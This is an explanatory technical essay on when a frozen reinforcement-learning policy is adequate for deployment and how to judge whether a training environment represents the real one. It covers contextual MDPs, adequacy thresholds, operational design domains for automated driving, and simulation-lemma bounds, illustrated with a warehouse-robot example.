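# When a Fixed Policy Suffices in Reinforcement Learning, and How to Judge Whether a Training Environment Is Representative

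## What a fixed policy is, and what it means for an environment to be representative

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed.

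In most applications, engineers train the policy in one set of environments, freeze its parameters (in current systems, usually the weights of a neural network) and use it in another. Robotics largely works this way. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) say that it is common to train a policy in a simulator during system design and then move the finished policy to the physical machine, though they also cite work in which the policy keeps adapting in use.

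A fixed policy is enough if the environments where it is used are similar enough to the training environments, or if one policy does well in all the environments where it is used. We need fairly precise terms to tell whether either condition holds.

### One known environment

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward r(s, a, s′) for that step. "Markov" refers to the central assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the current state was reached.

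The return is the discounted sum of the rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Because transitions involve chance, the return varies from run to run, and the value of the policy is the expected return.

A policy could in principle draw on every state and action so far. A memoryless policy looks only at the current state. One might expect the richer kind to do better, but in an MDP it cannot. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the proof for finitely many states and actions, and it starts from the Bellman equation, which ties the best achievable value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

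v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)), summing over s′

Applying the right-hand side of the equation to any two guesses at v shrinks the largest difference between them by at least the factor γ, so the equation has exactly one solution. A memoryless policy that picks a maximising action in every state attains that solution. Now suppose a policy that remembers its full history takes one step from state s and then collects v at the state it reaches. Whatever its history, its expected total is an average over actions, none of which is worth more than v(s). The same argument extends to H steps, after which the remaining return has weight γ to the power H. This weight vanishes as H grows, so the policy's expected return cannot exceed v(s). The same memoryless policy is therefore best from every starting state, and it needs no randomness.

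The same notes give a small example. From a start state, action A leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and action B reverses these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. An agent that knows p always chooses A if p is above one half and always chooses B if it is below. At p = 1 and γ = 0.9, this policy has a value of 4.74. Remembering earlier outcomes would not help, because they add no information about the next one once the agent knows p.

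Once the agent has an optimal policy for a single known MDP, it gains nothing from further learning. This depends largely on the MDP being known. In *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) recall the usual distinction between planning, which finds the best policy when the transition probabilities and rewards are given, and reinforcement learning, which finds it without them.

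### A family of environments

Deployed agents rarely face a single MDP. Hallak and colleagues introduced the contextual MDP to model this situation. It consists of a set of contexts and a function that assigns an MDP to each, all with the same states and actions. Their motivating example was a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, gender or device, which the site may have no record of.

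The running example here is an invented warehouse robot that carries bins from shelves to packing stations. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) opens with a similar robot, which must adjust its control to the weight of its load. The warehouse robot's state covers its position, its speed and the obstacles nearby, and its actions are motor and steering commands. Its context consists of the friction of the floor and the mass of the payload. A slick floor lengthens the stopping distance, and a heavy payload reduces the acceleration from a given motor force. Each episode is one delivery. The robot receives a reward of 1 if the bin arrives intact and on time and 0 if not, without discounting, so the value of a policy in a given context is its success rate there.

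The training distribution is how often each combination of floor and load comes up in the simulator, and the deployment distribution is how often each comes up in the real warehouse. The two differ because engineers choose the first, while the second depends on the weather, the cleaning schedule and what customers order.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, formalized this picture as a problem called zero-shot policy transfer. The problem specifies a contextual MDP, a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The learner may interact with the training contexts for a limited number of steps, and its score is the average return of the resulting policy over the test contexts, with no further training. In Procgen, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels, the standard protocol allows 25 million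 steps on 200 levels and then tests on the full range of levels.

In both formulations the context stays constant within an episode, which rules out cases such as a floor getting wet halfway through a delivery. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) extends the model to contexts that change from step to step according to their own transition probabilities.

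If the agent can observe the context, the context can be treated as part of the state, and the whole family becomes one large MDP. (Hallak and colleagues prefer to keep context and state separate because the enlarged state space splits into chains that never connect, but combining them is mathematically valid.) The theorem about memoryless policies then applies to the whole family. A robot with a friction sensor and a scale under its cargo bed needs only one memoryless policy, which uses both readings, to do as well on every floor as any agent could. If the context is hidden, the family is a partially observed MDP, and the guarantee no longer holds. The determinism of optimal stationary policies does not fully carry over either. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that such a problem has, in general, no single memoryless policy that is best from every underlying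 state.

### Memoryless, memory-based and continually learning agents

Grand-Clément's example shows how much an agent can lose when the context is hidden. Suppose p is either 0 or 1 and the agent does not know which. A memoryless policy can only fix some probability of choosing A. If it always chooses A, it earns nothing when p = 0. Its best guarantee comes from tossing a coin every time, which gives a value of 2.37 at γ = 0.9, half of what an agent that knew p would earn. A policy with memory tosses the coin only once, sees whether the action worked, and from then on repeats it if it did or switches if it did not. That earns 4.29 in either case. This is 0.45 less than an agent that knew p would earn, and the whole loss comes from the first choice.

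The rule "repeat what worked, otherwise switch" is as fixed as the coin toss, because no parameter changes in either. A memory-based policy like this is a fixed policy that takes earlier observations as input, usually through a recurrent network that carries a summary of the past from step to step. Kirk and colleagues define zero-shot transfer for such policies and expressly allow them to adapt within an episode. The warehouse robot, for example, might brake gently early in the run, register how far its wheels slip, and choose its speed accordingly.

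Memory helps only if the episode is long enough for the agent to use it. Hallak and colleagues observe that an agent incurs some loss in every new episode until it identifies the context. Because it may never do so in a very short episode, they suggest optimising for the worst context instead. A robot that first brakes hard at the edge of a loading dock has the same problem, because it has had no earlier hard stop to learn from.

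A continual learner differs from both kinds of fixed policy in that it updates its parameters throughout deployment. It can be hard to distinguish from a memory-based policy by observation, since both behave differently on wet and dry floors. But after a month, only the memory-based robot still runs the program that was tested. The quality of the starting policy matters for both, as Kirk and colleagues point out, because even an agent that will keep learning has to be safe when it is first switched on.

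An extra sensor that reports the context does not always help an agent in training, although in theory a policy that reads the context should never do worse than one that does not, since it could ignore the reading. Ndir and colleagues compared agents that could not see the context, agents that received it directly and agents that inferred it from recent experience, and added up the reward each collected over the course of training. On a simulated four-legged robot with varying torso mass, the agent that received the mass did worst (−20,673, against 57,552 for the agent without it), and their own method of inferring it did best (62,282). On a task in which a car of varying engine power climbs a hill, the agent that received the engine power did far better (1,104,599) than the same inference method (510,677) or the agent without the information (1,722). These totals come from the training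 environments, so they measure how readily each agent learned, not how well its policy transfers to other environments.

Even an agent that observes everything relevant can benefit from memory if its training was limited. In an experiment in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021), an agent had to name the clothing in pictures. A wrong guess lost the agent one point and let it guess again, and a right guess ended the episode. The picture determines the answer, so the optimal policy is memoryless, and a standard algorithm learned a memoryless policy from the training pictures. When that policy guessed wrong on a new picture, it repeated the same guess at every later step. A variant that moved to its next candidate after each wrong guess did equally well in training and better on the new pictures. The paper concludes that a small set of training contexts makes a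 fully observed task partially observed in effect, because the agent can see the context but has not learned what it implies. The theorem that a memoryless policy suffices applies to a known MDP, and limited training leaves the MDP partly unknown.

### When a policy is adequate

For someone about to deploy the robot, the question is narrower than whether its policy is optimal. Write V(π, c) for the value of policy π in context c. The policy is adequate, at a required return J and a tolerated share e, if

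Pr( V(π, c) < J ) ≤ e, with c drawn from the deployment distribution.

With J = 0.95 and e = 0.02, the warehouse robot must complete at least 95% of its deliveries in all but 2% of the combinations of floor and load, weighted by how often they occur. The probability on the left is the policy's violation risk, which one can only estimate from a sample of environments. The people who bear the losses from dropped bins choose J and e, which can't be derived from a theorem.

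Requiring a policy to be adequate is weaker than requiring it to be optimal in every context. If any policy is adequate, one that is optimal in every context is too, but an adequate policy may fall well short of the best on easy floors. This makes a single fixed policy plausible in many cases, because it only has to clear J and need not match a specialist on each floor.

However, a high average does not guarantee adequacy. Suppose one policy succeeds on every delivery in 95% of contexts and on half of the deliveries in the rest, for an average of 97.5%. Another succeeds on 96% of deliveries in every context. The first policy is better by the objective in zero-shot policy transfer, which is the average, but only the second is adequate at the levels above.

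Some requirements are impossible for any agent to meet. If oil on the floor limits even the best controller to 80% success, and oily floors make up 3% of contexts, then neither a better fixed policy nor continual learning will satisfy J = 0.95 and e = 0.02. The only options are to clean the floor or relax the requirement. Learning in deployment can help only in contexts where the policy performs below J and better performance is possible.

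### Representative for which conclusion

Engineers judge whether a policy is adequate mostly from its performance in environments other than those where it will be used, and they justify this by calling those environments representative. The word means little unless they state what conclusion the environments are meant to support. Three such conclusions are common, and each depends on different assumptions.

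| Conclusion | What must hold | How the warehouse simulator could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy is better | The order of the policies is the same in the simulator and in the warehouse | Simulated floors have too much grip, so the faster policy wins there and skids in reality |
| How well a policy will do | Its return in the simulator is within a stated tolerance of its return in the warehouse | The simulator leaves out worn wheels, and every success rate comes out too high |
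| That training there will transfer | The policy that a given training method produces there is adequate in the warehouse | The simulator has only a few floor layouts, and the robot memorises them |

An environment can pass one of these tests and fail another. If two policies score 99% and 97% in the simulator and 93% and 90% in the warehouse, the simulator ranking is correct, but the scores are six and seven points too high. If they score 96% and 95% in the simulator and 95% and 96% in the warehouse, each simulator score is off by only one point, but the ranking is wrong.

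A good training environment may, by design, be a poor predictor of real-world performance. Engineers often train across a much wider range of friction and payload than they expect to meet, a technique known as domain randomisation. Kirk and colleagues explain that widening the range of simulated contexts makes it more likely that the real ones lie close to it. A simulator full of icy floors and overloaded bins will understate the robot's success rate in an ordinary warehouse, but may still produce the policy that does best there. Conversely, measurements from a dozen real floors can give a fair idea of how well a finished policy performs, even though a robot trained only on those floors might learn little that applies to others.

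The difficulty remains even when the training environments are drawn from the deployment distribution, as another example from Ghosh and colleagues shows. A robot zookeeper has to find the otters in zoos it has not visited. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. It learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so map-reading works better there. In new zoos it misreads some maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, peeking is better. Training performance then gives the wrong ranking of the two strategies, even though the training zoos are a fair sample, because the robot has fitted its map-reading to those zoos. Testing both strategies on a large enough sample of zoos held out from training would have given the correct ranking.

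Held-out environments can also be used to measure the generalisation gap, which is the average return in training environments minus the average return in held-out ones. A small gap is evidence that the policy earns similar average returns in both, but not that it performs well. For example, a policy that acts at random is inadequate but, as Kirk and colleagues note, is likely to have a gap of zero.

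Whether a simulator is representative also depends on the policies in question. If a simulator models friction inaccurately, it may still predict the success rate almost exactly for a policy that moves the robot slowly, because the robot never comes near the limit of its grip. Its prediction can be badly wrong for a policy that moves the robot fast.

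## Listing what the deployed agent will meet

Before engineers can compare a simulator with a warehouse, they need a description of the warehouse. They should first check that the policy can run in both places, and then list the conditions that vary in the warehouse. Making the list takes far longer than the check, and most of the mistakes occur in that step.

### Whether the policy can run in both places

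A policy can run in two environments only if their observations and actions are compatible. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum, 2025) gives two conditions for running one policy in both its deployment environment and an assessment environment, a cheaper or safer setting in which developers observe it. First, every action available in assessment must also exist in deployment. Second, there must be two functions, φ_D and φ_A, that map the states of the deployment and assessment environments into a shared feature space X, which supplies the policy's input. Both conditions hold automatically if the assessment environment is a restricted copy of the deployment environment, such as the same warehouse with only five starting points.

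For the warehouse robot, the simulator supplies an exact position, while the real machine estimates its position from laser scans and wheel rotations. Coordinates in metres can serve as the common representation. The action condition fails if the simulated robot can slide sideways and the real one can't. It still holds if the real robot has a horn that the simulator lacks, because a policy trained in the simulator will never sound it. But a policy trained on the real robot might try to sound the horn in the simulator, so developers would need a rule for what happens then.

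A simulator and a robot can use the same data formats but differ in timing. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues that many deployed agents should keep learning, lists sensor sampling rates and the delay between sensing and acting among the differences between simulators and real robots. If a robot moves at 2 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second puts it 20 centimetres past its observed position by the time it acts. The policy still runs, so a compatibility check won't catch the delay, which therefore has to go on the list of factors.

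Compatible environments can also be very different. In one experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues, the deployment task was to cross a square with two obstacles in steps of 0.2, and the assessment environment was an open field with steps of 0.4. The same policy could run in both. A learned evaluator used three of the policy's steps from each of four starting points in the open field to predict its value in the obstacle course. The average error was 1.65, compared with 1.97 to 4.13 for standard estimates from logged data. But the evaluator had learned to interpret behaviour in the field by training on returns from the obstacle course, and engineers who have no results from deployment can't train one this way.

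### The factors and when they change

The next step is to list everything that varies in deployment and could affect the return. For each factor, engineers need to know its range, how often each value occurs, whether the agent can observe it, and how quickly it changes. Order records can supply the distribution of payloads, and friction meter readings can supply the distribution of floor friction. If nobody has measured a frequency, "unknown" is a better entry than a guess. The robot and the figures below are invented.

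| Factor | Range | Frequency | Can the robot observe it? | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload mass | 2–40 kg | Over 30 kg on 10% of deliveries | Yes, from a scale | Between episodes |
| Floor friction (coefficient) | 0.25–0.8 | Below 0.4 on 5% of deliveries | Only through wheel slip | Within an episode at wet patches, and over months as traffic polishes the floor |
| People and forklifts nearby | 0–6 | At least one on 60% of deliveries | Yes, if in line of sight | Within an episode |
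| Delay from sensing to acting | 20–150 ms | Over 100 ms on 2% of deliveries | Only if messages carry a time stamp | Within an episode |
| Lighting | 50–800 lux | Below 100 lux on 5% of deliveries | Yes, from the camera | Between episodes |
| Wheel wear | 0–4 mm of tread lost | Over 3 mm in the last month before replacement | No | Over months |
| Shelf layout | 12 layouts so far | A new one each quarter | Yes, from a map, if staff update it | Over months |
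| Delivery deadline | 3–6 minutes | Under 4 minutes for six weeks a year | Yes, if the order includes it | Seasonally |

The observation column helps determine what kind of fixed policy can work. An onboard scale measures payload directly, so a memoryless policy is enough for it. Friction can be detected only through wheel slip, so it favours a policy with memory.

The last column shows whether the contextual MDP, which assumes the context stays constant within an episode, is a fair model of the task. Payload fits this assumption, but wet patches do not, because a robot that tests its grip at the start of a run learns little about a patch further down the aisle. Wheel wear barely changes during one delivery, so each episode on its own fits the model, but the deployment distribution in December differs from the one in June.

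Slow changes also make the standard for adequacy ambiguous. Suppose the robot's policy falls below the required return in 7% of the contexts it meets during three winter months, and in none for the rest of the year. Its violation risk is 1.75% over the year, which is within a tolerance of 2%, but 7% during the winter, which is well above it. Whoever sets the tolerance must therefore state the period it covers.

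### Four sources of change after deployment

A table like this describes the warehouse on the day someone fills it in. Behdin and colleagues name four ways an agent's world changes afterwards, and checking each one is a good way to find missing rows.

Some of the situations a deployed agent meets result from its own actions. When the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, the driver moves across the city, which changes the set of drivers available to the next passenger. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content may change what its users like. In the warehouse, workers who learn that the robot always gives way may start walking in front of it, so it meets more people than expected from the count before launch.

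It is debatable whether this counts as a change in the environment. If the state included the position of every driver or the tastes of every user, the transition probabilities could stay constant, and an ordinary MDP would describe the task. Behdin and colleagues instead use a model in which the next observation may depend on the whole history of observations and actions, and the agent can never return to an earlier history. Under either description, someone writing the list has to ask what the policy will alter and whether the agent will be able to observe the change.

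Changes in dynamics outside the agent's control include the seasons, ageing hardware and market shifts. Behdin and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm that repeats one task. Its environment seems constant until wear in the joints makes the arm inaccurate. The categories overlap here, since a policy that brakes hard wears out the wheels faster. The table should record when wear depends on the policy, because a wear rate measured under a gentle policy will be too low for an aggressive one.

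Goals can change while the physical world stays the same. The warehouse may start to handle glassware and count a delivery as a failure if the bin tilts by more than five degrees. This changes the reward function, so a policy that was adequate before may no longer be. Regulators and managers usually announce such changes, which makes them easier to plan for than wheel wear.

The remaining source is novelty, or sequences of observations and actions unlike anything in training. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Behdin and colleagues point out that it keeps encountering code patterns outside its training data. They call the dangerous cases black swans, rare events with very large losses that an agent may treat as impossible. A sprinkler bursting over a loading bay would be a black swan for the robot.

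If someone foresees the first three kinds of change, they can enter them in the table with a range and a date. Novelty by definition can't be listed in advance, so the table can only specify what the robot does when its readings fall outside every listed range. A slow indoor vehicle, for example, might stop and call for help. Whether any of these changes requires the agent to keep learning is a separate question.

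### How automated driving writes its list

Makers of automated vehicles already have to produce such a description, called the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicle types in the EU, leaves the manufacturer to set the boundaries. The 2022 text lists the conditions the system must recognise: rain and snow, time of day, light intensity, fog, lane markings, category of road and, where applicable, geographical area. An amendment to several definitions (European Commission, 2026) now describes automated valet parking by reference to an ODD instead of predefined parking facilities.

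The regulation requires the system to detect when a listed condition no longer holds, anticipate when it is about to leave the domain and, at the boundary, stop the vehicle in a safe place. The planned deceleration should not normally exceed 4 metres per second squared. At 50 kilometres an hour, a vehicle braking that hard needs about 24 metres to stop, so it must recognise a fog bank at least that far ahead to stop before entering it.

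A warehouse operator could use the same approach and declare that the robot does not work on oily floors. That would remove oil from the deployment distribution, but only if something detects the oil. The robot can't see it, so staff would have to close the aisle. The operator also has to decide how to count a delivery that the robot abandons at the boundary, since the robot stopped safely but the bin did not arrive.

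Besides conditions, the European Commission requires manufacturers to select scenarios, which are sequences or combinations of situations for testing the system. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable situations in normal driving, such as a car merging ahead. Critical scenarios include rare edge cases and difficult conditions, such as heavy rain or camera glare from low sun. Failure scenarios begin with a broken component. The warehouse table still needs a row for broken components, because a scale that sticks at 10 kilograms turns weight from an observable factor into a hidden one.

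Other jurisdictions are adopting the same approach. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), and an official told AFP he expected them to enter into force in January 2027 (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). According to the law firm Bennett Jones, manufacturers must present a safety case rather than meet fixed performance metrics (*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A safety case is a documented argument that the system is safe, with evidence from simulation, closed tracks and real roads across the whole ODD. Regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*,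 2026). Detailed guidance on applying the rules was still in draft in the spring, and a revised version is due to be submitted in September 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

Coverage can be defined numerically. Suppose engineers divide each of the seven conditions in the EU list into four bands, such as no rain, light rain, steady rain and downpour. That gives 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations, too many to try on a track. They might instead require that every two bands from different conditions occur together in at least one test. There are 21 pairs of conditions with 16 combinations each, or 336 in all. Each test covers 21 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. Those tests may still miss combinations of three conditions, such as heavy rain at night on an unmarked road.

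Another measure weights each combination by how often it occurs and adds up the weights of those that the tests include:

coverage = Σ P(c), summing over the tested combinations c

A coverage of 0.97 means that 3% of driving takes place in untested combinations of conditions. The two measures can disagree sharply because a few hundred ordinary combinations may account for nearly all driving, while the rest include many of the dangerous ones, so it is sensible to report both. Neither shows whether the vehicle passed its tests, and both depend on the list of conditions and the width of the bands. For example, merging steady rain with downpours raises the coverage without any extra tests.

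### How the list goes wrong

A factor that nobody thought to list does not lower the coverage figure. For example, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that in April 2026 the British research group WMG proposed a correction to the draft UN guidance's text on safety cases, because the ODD contains no definition of traffic behaviour. A list without traffic behaviour would treat two cities with the same weather, light and road types as one environment, even if their drivers differ in how closely they follow and how readily they let others merge.

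Results can sometimes expose a factor missing from the list. Suppose the robot makes 400 deliveries in each of two halls, with the same recorded mix of friction and payload, and succeeds on 98% in one and 90% in the other. The standard error of the difference is about 1.7 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the eight-point gap. Either something unlisted differs between the halls, or the bands for friction and payload are too wide. The draft UN rules make a similar check routine. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must monitor vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events and use what they learn to refine their list of hazards. Such monitoring finds a hazard only after a vehicle in service has met it, which is a reason to start with a small fleet.

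Logs from an earlier policy mislead in a different way, because they record the conditions that policy met. Suppose the loading dock is wet a tenth of the time, and human dispatchers send all deliveries there when it is dry but only one in ten when it is wet. Wet floors will then make up 0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 1.1%, of the logged trips to the dock. A new policy that goes there in all weather will find the floor wet on 10% of its trips, about nine times as often as in the log, even though every log entry is accurate.

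The earlier policy also limits which actions the log contains. If the robot never drove faster than 1 metre per second under that policy, the log contains no braking from 2 metres per second. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4, that increase in speed raises the shortest stopping distance from 13 centimetres to 51. Deshmukh and colleagues note that estimates of a policy's value from logged data are often heavily biased if the data cover too few of the states and actions that the policy will visit. More logs from the slow policy would not help, so someone has to drive the robot fast in an empty hall and measure its stopping distance.

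Combinations of unusual states can make a policy fail too often, even when every factor is on the list with the right frequency. Suppose six independent factors are each in an unusual state on 5% of deliveries. Any particular pair of unusual states coincides on only 0.25% of deliveries, but there are 15 pairs, and the chance that at least two factors are unusual at once is 3.3%. If the policy copes with any one unusual state but fails whenever two coincide, its failure rate exceeds a tolerance of 2%, even though no single row of the table shows a problem.

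Real factors are rarely independent. Rain, for example, wets the floor near the doors and darkens the hall. If low friction and poor light each occur on 5% of deliveries and always arrive together, the combination is twenty times as common as multiplying the two frequencies would suggest. The engineers can't detect this from a separate list of frequencies for each factor. They need records that give the friction, light and payload of the same delivery, so that they can count the combinations directly.

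## Measuring how far the training environment differs from the deployed one

Once engineers have listed the conditions, they can check how closely the simulator reproduces each combination of floor and load, one at a time. (How often each combination occurs is a separate difference, to be handled when choosing training environments.) For a single combination, the simulator and the warehouse are two MDPs with the same states and actions. The most important measure is how much a policy's value changes from one to the other, and a result called the simulation lemma bounds that change.

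### The simulation lemma

Over all states and actions, let ρ be the largest difference in expected reward between the two MDPs, and let d be the largest total variation distance between their next-state distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. At d = 0.01, if a skid has a 3% chance at the next step in the simulator, its chance in the deployed environment is between 2% and 4%. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ).

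Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to work on exploration by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, and set out the usual proof. It takes one policy and writes its value in each MDP as the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Let D be the largest difference between the two values in any state. That difference has three sources:

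- The immediate rewards differ by at most ρ.
- The next states differ. Moving a share d of the probability from the best state to the worst changes the expected value by at most d/(1 − γ), which the discount reduces to γd/(1 − γ).
- The same next state may have different values in the two MDPs, which contributes at most γD.

So D ≤ ρ + γd/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the classical bound:

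D ≤ ρ/(1 − γ) + γd/(1 − γ)²

This bound is looser than it needs to be. The recursion adds a loss for diverging next states at every step, even though two runs that have already diverged cannot diverge again. Over a long run, the probabilities counted in these losses can add up to more than 100%.

A tighter bound comes from running the policy in both MDPs at once with shared random numbers, a device known as coupling. At each step the two next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − d, so one can draw the two next states in such a way that they coincide with at least that probability. After t steps the runs are still together with probability at least (1 − d)ᵗ. If the reward functions are the same, the runs earn equal rewards while they are together, and once they separate their rewards differ by at most 1 per step. The expected difference at step t is therefore at most 1 − (1 − d)ᵗ. Discounting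 and summing over all steps gives

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d))

Lobel and Parr reach the same formula by tracking the overlap between the two state distributions. If the rewards also differ, the numerator of the last fraction becomes 1 − ρ. The table shows both bounds for equal rewards and d = 0.01.

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible value | Tight bound on the change | Classical bound |
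|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 909 | 9,990 |

The tight bound is the best possible using ρ and d alone, because Lobel and Parr give a pair of MDPs that attains it. Both MDPs have two states, like a machine that earns 1 per step while it runs and nothing once it has broken down. The machine never breaks down in the simulator, but in reality it has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step and is never repaired. At γ = 0.99, its value is 100 in the simulator and 50.3 in reality.

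### Why long horizons defeat the worst case

The tight bound, as a share of the highest possible value, is γd/(1 − γ + γd). This share reaches about a half when d equals 1 − γ, so longer tasks need a smaller mismatch to keep the same guarantee. At γ = 0.99, d must be below about 0.0005 to guarantee a loss of no more than 5% of the highest possible value.

The warehouse robot's rewards are undiscounted, but its episodes are long. If it makes ten decisions a second, a three-minute delivery takes 1,800 steps, and its success rates in the simulator and the warehouse can differ by up to 1 − (1 − d)¹⁸⁰⁰. At d = 0.01 this limit exceeds 99.99%, which guarantees almost nothing. Guaranteeing a difference of at most two percentage points requires a d of about 0.000011, or one in 89,000. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a simpler limit, the number of steps times the one-step error, capped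 at 1, which is almost the same when d is this small.

Engineers can't realistically check such a figure. Even if they could recognise every discrepancy, they would need about 267,000 trials without one to rule out a rate of one in 89,000 with 95% confidence, for just one action in one state.

The guarantee is weaker still for a policy trained in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that the policy with the highest simulated value can fall short of the best policy in the real environment by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it ranks first. With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, twice the bound is 99.5 out of 100. The same factor of two applies when engineers use a simulator to choose among finished policies. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* proves that the choice is certain to be right if the best candidate's true lead over the runner-up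 is more than twice the largest error in the estimated values. If the simulated success rates are off by at most three points, a true lead of more than six points guarantees the right choice.

Total variation has a further drawback for machines that move through continuous space. If the simulator puts the robot 1 millimetre from where it really ends up, the two predictions do not overlap, and d is 1, just as it would be for an error of 10 metres. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound for deterministic dynamics that depends on the distance between the predicted and the true next state. It requires γL < 1, where L is the largest factor by which one step under the policy can widen the gap between two nearby states. If γ = 0.99, L = 0.9, and the reward along the policy changes by at most 1 per metre, a dynamics error of 1 millimetre per step lowers the return by at most 0.91 out of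 100. This bound is far more useful, but at γ = 0.99 its condition fails once L exceeds about 1.01. A ledge can easily violate it, since two robots a millimetre apart at the edge can be a metre apart a moment later.

### Which differences change the value

All these bounds assume the worst about where the mismatch occurs and what follows from it. There is also an exact formula, with no inequality in it. Write V_S for the policy's value in the simulator and V_W for its value in the warehouse, from the same starting state. Then

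V_W − V_S = Σ γᵗ E[ r_W − r_S + γ( E_W V_S(s′) − E_S V_S(s′) ) ], summing over steps t

The outer expectation is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the warehouse. The term r_W − r_S is the difference in reward at each state and action. The inner bracket compares the average value of the next state s′ under the warehouse's transitions with its average value under the simulator's, using the simulator's value function for both.

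This holds because we can compare runs whose first t steps take place in the warehouse and the rest in the simulator. With t = 0 the value of such a run is V_S, and as t grows its value approaches V_W. Moving the switch one step later changes the environment for only one step, and the resulting change in value equals the term for that step. Adding up these changes gives the difference between V_W and V_S. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, prove the version for episodes of fixed length, and Modhe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the discounted version. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the comparison to policies that depend on the whole history, so it also covers a robot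 that remembers how far its wheels slipped.

The formula also holds with the two MDPs swapped, using the states visited in the simulator and the values from the warehouse. In both versions, either the visited states or the values must come from deployment. Taking both from the simulator gives only an approximation, and a poor one if the deployed policy reaches states it never reached in simulation.

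Suppose the simulated walls are grey and the real ones are blue. If the state includes the camera image, the predicted and real next states never match, so d = 1 and the simulation lemma allows any loss up to the maximum. But if the policy ignores colour, a state with blue walls has the same value as the same state with grey ones, so every term in the sum is zero and the success rate does not change.

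Now suppose the only difference is the friction along a ledge at the loading dock. In the simulator the robot never slides off, while in the warehouse it has a 0.1% chance of doing so at each step beside the ledge. One route passes the ledge for 100 steps, and from anywhere on that stretch the simulated success rate is 97%. A fall reduces it to zero, so each step beside the ledge lowers the route's success rate by 0.001 × 0.97, multiplied by the chance that the robot gets that far. These losses add up to 9.2 percentage points, so the real success rate is about 88%. A policy that takes the robot down the middle aisle has the same success rate in the warehouse as in the simulator.

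By the worst-case measure, the change in wall colour (d = 1) is a thousand times as large as the change in friction (d = 0.001), yet only the change in friction does any harm. The lemma's bound is too loose even for friction, since it allows a loss of up to 83 points over 1,800 steps.

The conclusion about wall colour holds only for policies that ignore colour. If blue walls cause the policy's vision network to make small steering errors, a state with a blue image has a lower value than the same state with a grey image, and the small losses add up over the delivery. Distance measured this way therefore depends on the policy as well as the two environments.

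Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make a similar point with the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static scores badly on any measure that compares whole trajectories, even though every policy has the same value in it as in reality. They also warn that matching only the best achievable value is too weak a requirement, because two MDPs can have the same best value but no near-optimal policy in common. In that case, training in one does not prepare an agent for the other.

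Where the errors occur also matters. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) bounds how far a policy that is optimal in a learned simulator falls short of the best policy in the true environment. The bound depends on the simulator's average one-step error along the paths of these two policies, and errors elsewhere do not affect it. If the average total variation error is 0.0001 along both paths and γ = 0.99, the shortfall is at most about 4 out of 100. The bound still contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)² because it replaces the difference in next-state value with its largest possible size.

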